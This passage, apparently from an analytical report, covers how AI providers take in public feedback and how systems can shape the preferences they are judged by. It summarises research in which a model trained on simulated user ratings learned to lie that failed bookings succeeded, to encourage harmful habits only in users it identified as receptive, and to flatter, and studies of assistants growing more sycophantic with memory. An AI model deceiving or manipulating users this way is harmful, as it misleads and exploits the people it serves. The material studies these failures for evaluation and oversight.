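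OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 of them. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their choice, but they did not comment on the Model Spec itself. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. This figure measures agreement at one point in time, and it may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranking model, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

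The researchers turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a language model suggested changes to the document and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and existing product plans. Nobody showed the final proposals to the participants, so OpenAI can't be sure they reflect what people meant.

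OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, lists these outcomes, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same ones:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the politician, party or campaign | Adopted | The old wording was open to interpretation |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individual targeting |
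| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

OpenAI adopted the proposal that required the least change in its models. It calls a proposal a clarification when the behaviour participants want already fits the document's principles. If the models were already writing such political content, users would see no difference under the new wording.

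OpenAI had reason to be cautious about the other two proposals. Participants ranked answers to individual prompts, so they may not have considered how millions of tailored political messages might affect an election. OpenAI also points out that they did not weigh erotica against children's safety. Evaluators should record when a provider refuses a popular proposal, even if the refusal is right.

About seven weeks later, Altman returned to the deferred proposal and announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for adults who had verified their age, as reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025). He could have made this decision without the survey. OpenAI had already intended to allow such content eventually, and Altman defended the decision by saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and that adults should have some leeway, as they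 do with R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). An announcement also doesn't change an assistant's behaviour, so an evaluator should wait until the product is released before counting it as a response.

### From a changed rule to changed behaviour

The survey's prompts came from the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, so people probably answered no more than six and a half months before the August decisions. The new wording was due in the next version of the document, and the models could take longer to change. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training can lag behind. An evaluator should therefore record separate dates for the decision, the new text and the new behaviour.

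OpenAI has released a set of tests that measure how well successive models follow the Model Spec. It reports broad improvement over time, but acknowledges that a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules. An evaluator could still use the tests to compare how much models improved on a rule that OpenAI changed after public input with how much they improved on rules it left alone. If newer models improved only on the changed rule, the new wording probably had an effect.

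She would then have to ask why OpenAI changed the wording. OpenAI attributes most updates to public feedback, problems found internally, new safety policies or new products, and these can coincide. Rule changes have also become harder to notice. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said it would not write a blog post about every future update, so anyone who wants a complete history has to compare the published versions.

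### Whether later rounds followed

In February 2025, before the August survey, OpenAI said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to the Model Spec. The two rounds could be the start of a regular process, but because their questions differed, they can't show whether public opinion changed in between.

A later study came closer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the August survey's data to build lists of what people wanted in an answer to each prompt. They then tested the lists with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones, who each ranked three answers per prompt. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the lists a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

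The returning participants saw prompts that they had judged before, but only one of the three answers came from the first study. Nobody compared the same two answers twice, which could have shown whether their preferences had changed. The design suits Hitzig and colleagues' purpose, which was to test their lists. A test of responsiveness would repeat some of the original comparisons, include duplicates within a session to measure noise, and then check whether later models followed any real change in preferences.

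In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, ran the Collective Constitutional AI project, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting rules and another on its own rules, using the same method for both, so differences between the two models probably came from the rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and was about as good at language and maths. But these were research models, and the public was consulted only once. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that it had sought feedback from outside experts, but they are not a substitute for the public.

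### Consulting stakeholders once

Other developers also tend to consult people only once. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research papers about AI projects that involved stakeholders, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. In 68 of the projects, developers used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to find out what people preferred or valued, but in 57 of those they did so only once.

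Some of the projects trained a model to vote on a stakeholder's behalf. Delgado and colleagues call the preferences behind such a model a snapshot of the person's values, and warn that the model can become outdated as those values change. An outdated model will keep casting votes that the person would no longer cast.

One interviewee, whose team was building a system to allocate resources, saw people's preferences change during the consultation. The team asked participants to choose between pairs of options. Some began by favouring options that gave them access to resources nearby. After several choices, they started to wonder whether they should also consider poverty and income, which might matter more to others. The interviewee compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target".

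The questions themselves prompted this change, unlike the changes that most tests of responsiveness are designed to detect. A developer who averaged all the answers would mix the earlier view with the later one. A developer who asked again a year later might find that people had returned to their first view or no longer held either.

Another interviewee was designing a system to match members of an online platform with each other. The platform had hundreds of thousands of members, but only a few hundred were available at any time, so the best way to match them kept changing. The interviewee could not ask everyone again each time, so they used simulations with simplified versions of members' preferences.

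There were also more ordinary obstacles: funding ran out, academic projects had to fit into a semester, and company researchers had to meet management's targets. One industry interviewee admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours, but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues argue that this isn't always true, because a token consultation can replace a more serious one.

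Most of this evidence comes from research projects, and seven of the twelve interviewees worked in universities. A company with millions of users and a large budget should find it easier to consult people again. OpenAI got roughly two-thirds of its survey participants to return within months. But more frequent consultation would not by itself give people more influence. In 74 of the 80 projects, the leaders chose who took part. Only 8 projects let stakeholders give input on the model itself, such as what it should optimise, and none let them decide against using AI.

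### What NIST and the EU ask of providers

The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations keep collecting feedback after release. Under its Measure 3.3, organisations should set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions, and should use this feedback when they evaluate the system.

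An organisation could satisfy Measure 3.3 by counting complaints every month and including the number in its evaluation reports, without changing the system. Measure 4.3 of the same framework comes closer to responsiveness because it involves identifying and documenting measurable improvements or declines in performance, based on consultation with affected people and data from real use. But it doesn't include a comparison that would show whether the feedback caused any improvement.

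The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its monitoring duty under Article 72 covers only providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, but the article does not require providers to ask the people affected what they want.

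Article 20 of the Act requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. A provider might therefore have to show that it fixed a recruitment tool that discriminated against women, but it would not have to show that it responded to applicants who found a lawful tool unpleasant to use.

Article 72 will also have little practical effect until the requirements for high-risk systems apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. A general chatbot like ChatGPT isn't high-risk merely because many people use it, so the article would probably not have covered either GPT-4o episode.

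### Why a count of adopted suggestions misleads

Providers that want to show they listen may report how many suggestions they adopted. Suppose a company announces that it adopted 12. That would be 80 percent of 15 suggestions, but 3 percent of 400. If ten of the 12 were wording changes or already planned, public input made a difference in at most two cases.

Reporting the percentage of suggestions adopted would be better, but a company can raise it by asking only about things it is willing to change. If developers never offer the option of not using AI, a wish to stop using it is unlikely to appear even among the refused suggestions. Developers did not offer that option in any of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied.

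A count also leaves out people nobody asked. Suppose 80 percent of participants want a change, but the survey could reach only 60 percent of the people affected. Overall support could be anywhere from 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8), if nobody in the remaining 40 percent wants the change, to 88 percent, if all of them do. A larger survey of the same 60 percent would not narrow this range. OpenAI's participants all read English, but many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 did not. The interviewee with the resource-allocation system had started with people who were easy to contact, and admitted that this left out the groups the project was most meant to benefit.

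A more useful public record would list every suggestion with its date, the number and kind of people who supported it, the decision and the reason, and whether the change was already planned. The refused suggestions would also provide a comparison for the before-and-after design. If a new model moved 15 points towards what people wanted on the adopted suggestions and 14 points on the refused ones, the decision to adopt would explain only about one point. An evaluator who saw only the adopted suggestions could credit the consultation with all 15. The comparison would be rough, because companies tend to refuse the suggestions that are hardest to carry out.

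## Studies of systems that influence the feedback they receive

A system can come to match its users' preferences by adapting to them or by changing them. For example, a news service may satisfy its readers equally well by learning their tastes or by giving them new ones. Most of the tests described so far would miss the difference because the systems could not influence the test users as they can influence real people. The automated accounts in the YouTube and TikTok audits followed scripts that no video could alter, and the simulated users in HorizonBench changed only when the generator changed them.

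### A decision process in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers often describe a system that acts over time as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next situation, and a *reward function* that scores each step. The reward function normally stays fixed.

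Carroll and colleagues let it vary. They add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what the system does. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's action a affects both the next situation s′ and the next cognitive state θ′:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A person can therefore value the same action differently before and after their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which preferences count, because the mathematics doesn't determine which ones should.

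Under one definition, a system influences a person's preferences if it changes how they would have developed had the system done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence them if every plan that scores best changes them in this way.

### Three periods of news

Suppose a service can send a reader accurate or sensational news. With her initial taste, she gives accurate news 1 point per period and sensational news 0. One period of sensational news changes her taste, after which she gives sensational news 2 points and accurate news 0.

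| What the service sends | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate news, scored by her taste at the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sensational news, scored by her taste at the time | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sensational news, scored by her initial taste | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Influencing her with sensational news scores 4 against 3 for accurate news when judged by her current preferences, but 0 against 3 when judged by her initial ones. The result also depends on how many periods the service plans for. Over n periods, sensational news earns 2(n − 1) and accurate news earns n, so they tie at two periods, and sensational news's lead grows by one point with each period after that.

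An evaluator who tracked the reader's ratings would see 0, 2, 2 for the sensational service and 1, 1, 1 for the accurate one. The rising scores look the same as those of a system that is learning what she likes, and the sensational service also scores higher in period 3 alone. The evaluator would count no false updates, because her preference really did change.

Dynamic regret does slightly better. The sensational service has a regret of 1, because accurate news would have pleased her more in period 1, while the accurate service has a regret of 0. But the sensational service adds no regret after period 1, so over a year of daily news its regret would still be 1, while its total score would be 728, compared with 365 for the accurate service.

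### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system whose users' preferences can change. Four of them differ mainly in which of the user's preferences are used to score the system. The scores below are for the news example and assume that the reader's taste would have stayed the same without the service.

| Preferences that do the scoring | Sensational v accurate news | Main objection |
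|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 to 3 | Locks in what she wanted at the start, even if she later has good reason to want something else |
| Current | 4 to 3 | Rewards the service for making her easier to please |
| Final | 6 to 3 | Ignores all her earlier objections, so the reward for influence is larger still |
| Those she would have had without the service | 0 to 3 | Gives no credit for helping her improve on the course she was already on |

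The score is 6 because the first period is also scored by her final taste, even though she disliked it at the time. For the last row, if she would have acquired the taste for sensational news by period 2 anyway, the best plan would be accurate news first and sensational news afterwards, for a score of 5.

An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he dislikes it throughout.

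The other four standards have problems too. One maximises current satisfaction but forbids changing how the user's preferences would otherwise have developed, so in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only acceptable plan is to do nothing. Another is limited to the next step. That would protect the news reader but encourage clickbait, which pleases people at once and reduces their trust later. A third requires somebody to choose one set of preferences as the correct one.

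Carroll and colleagues propose the last standard themselves. It allows influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that meet this condition, it rules out any plan that another improves on by one of those functions without being worse by the rest. They concede that the standard is often too cautious to allow anything. It can also be permissive. If the reader gives 0 points to no news, sensational news passes because even her initial taste rates it no lower than 0. Sensational news would fail if she had initially rated it even slightly below 0.

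Developers often choose a standard implicitly through how they train a system. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommendation system to maximise clicks over time comes closest to using current preferences, since people click on what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished answers is closer to using final preferences, because people judge each answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

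The incentive may differ when a system serves a group. Klassen and colleagues point out that less varied preferences might be easier to satisfy, so a system could score better by making people's preferences more alike.

### Training on simulated approval

An early experiment showed that a language model could learn to exploit the users who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over repeated rounds of conversation with simulated users. After each round, the model was trained on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, some wanted to book a ticket, some were undecided about doing something risky, and some asked about politics.

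Within a few cycles, the model learned to encourage harmful habits and agree with extreme political views. Its booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them their booking had gone through.

In a further experiment on the harmful habits, only 2 percent of users rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An evaluator would be more likely to detect such behaviour by sending the same request from two accounts that differ only in how dependent the user seems.

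The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training material. When a second model removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

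The experiment is stronger evidence of what training on approval can produce than of how often it does so. A language model played the users, following instructions about what to reward, and Williams and colleagues accept that most real people would not rate answers this way. They argue that a small minority who did would be enough to produce the behaviour. Training on users' ratings was realistic, since OpenAI did so in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

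In most of these tests the users' preferences did not change. The model learned which answers they already rewarded, so the results are closer to flattery and deception than to the news example. The exception is the test with undecided users, in which the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of the risky choice. More users then made that choice, and the users who made it rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumed that the users would enjoy the result.

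### Assistants that agree more when they know the user

More recent studies have tested whether ordinary assistants become more agreeable as they accumulate information about a person. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot for about two weeks, during which the students made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models these chat histories, along with ten personal conflicts in which the user asks whether he was wrong. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be at fault.

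An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Some answers were generated with the full conversation history and others with a *memory profile*, a short summary of the user written by a language model. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points compared with no history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | With conversation history | With memory profile |
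|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Part of this has causes other than knowledge of the user. Jain and colleagues also tried histories of the same length made up of unrelated factual conversations, and these raised the figure by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Most of Gemini's 12-point increase with real conversations could therefore come from having any long text in the context. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the information itself. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, suggests that the problem is avoidable.

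The comparison is between having a history and having none, so it doesn't show whether agreement grows from one conversation to the next. An evaluator could test that by asking about the same conflicts after 10, 50 and 90 queries.

Tests of stored memories give similar results. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examined three popular memory systems across several sessions and found that they may increase sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) gives a model memories that contain a clearly false belief or an extreme view, then asks a question that doesn't call for the user's opinion. In some cases, the user claims to be an expert and the model repeats the user's mistake.

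None of the students had asked to be told they were right, although a model that agrees more as it learns about someone can look responsive because its answers change with what he tells it. Political explanations are harder to judge. Jain and colleagues found that when a model correctly guessed a student's politics, the student rated its explanations as closer to his own views, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Some people would call that good personalisation, at least unless it made their views more extreme.

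### How people change with repeated use

Several experiments have looked for changes in users. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

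Because the assignment was random, the conversations probably caused most of this 25-point difference. According to the published counts, preference for AI rose only about 2 points, from 67.7 percent, among people who talked to AI, and fell about 17 points, from 62.2 percent, among people who talked to a human. Most of the change seems to have come from people who talked to a human and either liked it better than they expected or wanted the same partner again. The study had no group that talked to nobody, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed without a conversation.

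Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the study, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose AI to discuss personal issues.

| Topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Change (points) |
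|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Their own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | +6.5 |

The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent (people could choose both). This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same surveys. But the groups already differed at the start by more than random assignment would usually produce. The analysis also covered only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but this may not remove all of the bias.

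In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how agreeable an assistant was in a study of 1,364 people. For three weeks, participants discussed personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no conversations. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions.

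People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from the chatbot, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. Those who used the affirming chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with other people. These effects are small. They reflect what affirmation adds to using a chatbot, and measuring the effect of using one at all would require a comparison with the fourth group.

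In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels. Of these, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the affirming style, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A provider that followed this feedback would choose the style that left people less satisfied with their friends.

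Personalisation may matter less than expected. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of an intake survey, and a third's had no personal information. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their views of its competence and usefulness changed mainly because of repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. However, everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the change attributed to repeated use could come from answering the same questions every day.

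Sycophantic systems can also shift people's beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), two experiments with 1,604 people compared affirming and non-affirming replies about conflicts with others. In Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, people became less willing to consider their own part in the conflict. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that people trying to work out a hidden number rule with an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. People often grow more confident with practice, so this result needs to be compared with that of another group, who saw random examples that fitted the true rule and sometimes contradicted their guesses.

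### Separating adaptation from influence

None of these experiments measured both how much a system adapted to its users and how much it changed them. To measure both, an evaluator would randomly assign people to use the system or not, and measure their preferences somewhere the system doesn't control. People without access show how preferences would have changed anyway, so they are a practical substitute for the system that does nothing in Carroll and colleagues' definition.

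To help identify the cause, a third group uses a fixed version of the system that ignores their feedback. In this invented example, people taking an independent survey choose between accurate and sensational headlines from other publishers.

| Group | Prefer sensational, before | Prefer sensational, after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 20% | 23% | +3 |
| Fixed version | 20% | 26% | +6 |
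| Adaptive version | 20% | 38% | +18 |

About 3 points of the change would have happened without the service. Subtracting them leaves 3 points caused by the fixed version and 15 by the adaptive one, so adapting to feedback accounts for 12 of the 15. Inconsistent answers would affect all three groups about equally, so they shouldn't bias the comparison if the groups are large.

Clicks inside the service would be a poor substitute for the survey, because a reader offered nine sensational stories and one accurate one will probably click on more sensational stories, whatever her taste. Surveying people again a few weeks after they lose access would show whether their preferences had changed or they had just got used to what was on the page.

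Comparing matched scripted accounts, which the service can't influence, can measure adaptation separately. If the service responds strongly to the scripted accounts and the people in the study hardly change, it is mostly adapting. A weak response to the scripts and a large change in people would suggest that the service is influencing them. Many services will do some of both.

The comparison with non-users is the hardest part to arrange. People without access to one chatbot can open another, so evaluators should record what else participants use. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the fourth group received no task between the first and last surveys. Users can also tell non-users what they read, which makes the groups more alike and the influence look smaller than it is.

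### When influence is welcome

Useful advice often changes what people want. A student may start a course to pass an exam and come to love the subject because her tutor taught it well. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which people may use mainly in order to be influenced. An evaluator who finds 15 points of influence therefore can't conclude from that alone that the system has failed.

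The formal structure also doesn't determine whether influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues' main example is a system that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and approve of afterwards. They show that changing only the story, while keeping all the numbers the same, can make the influence seem desirable. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad to have changed helps little, because the conspiracy theorist would be glad too.

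Evaluators can learn more by looking at how a user's preference changed. A chatbot that persuades someone with true, relevant information is doing what an adviser should, but Williams and colleagues' model persuaded undecided users by leaving out the drawbacks. Evaluators can check the conversations for false claims and omissions, and test whether people keep the new preference after learning what was left out.

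An evaluator can also measure an outcome that people cared about before they started using the system. The tutor's student wanted to pass her exam, so her marks are a fair test of the tutoring whatever she now thinks of the subject. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly tested whether the affirming chatbot brought the benefits that usually follow from feeling understood by other people. Its users felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, but they ended up no more intellectually humble than users of the neutral version and felt no better understood by the people around them.
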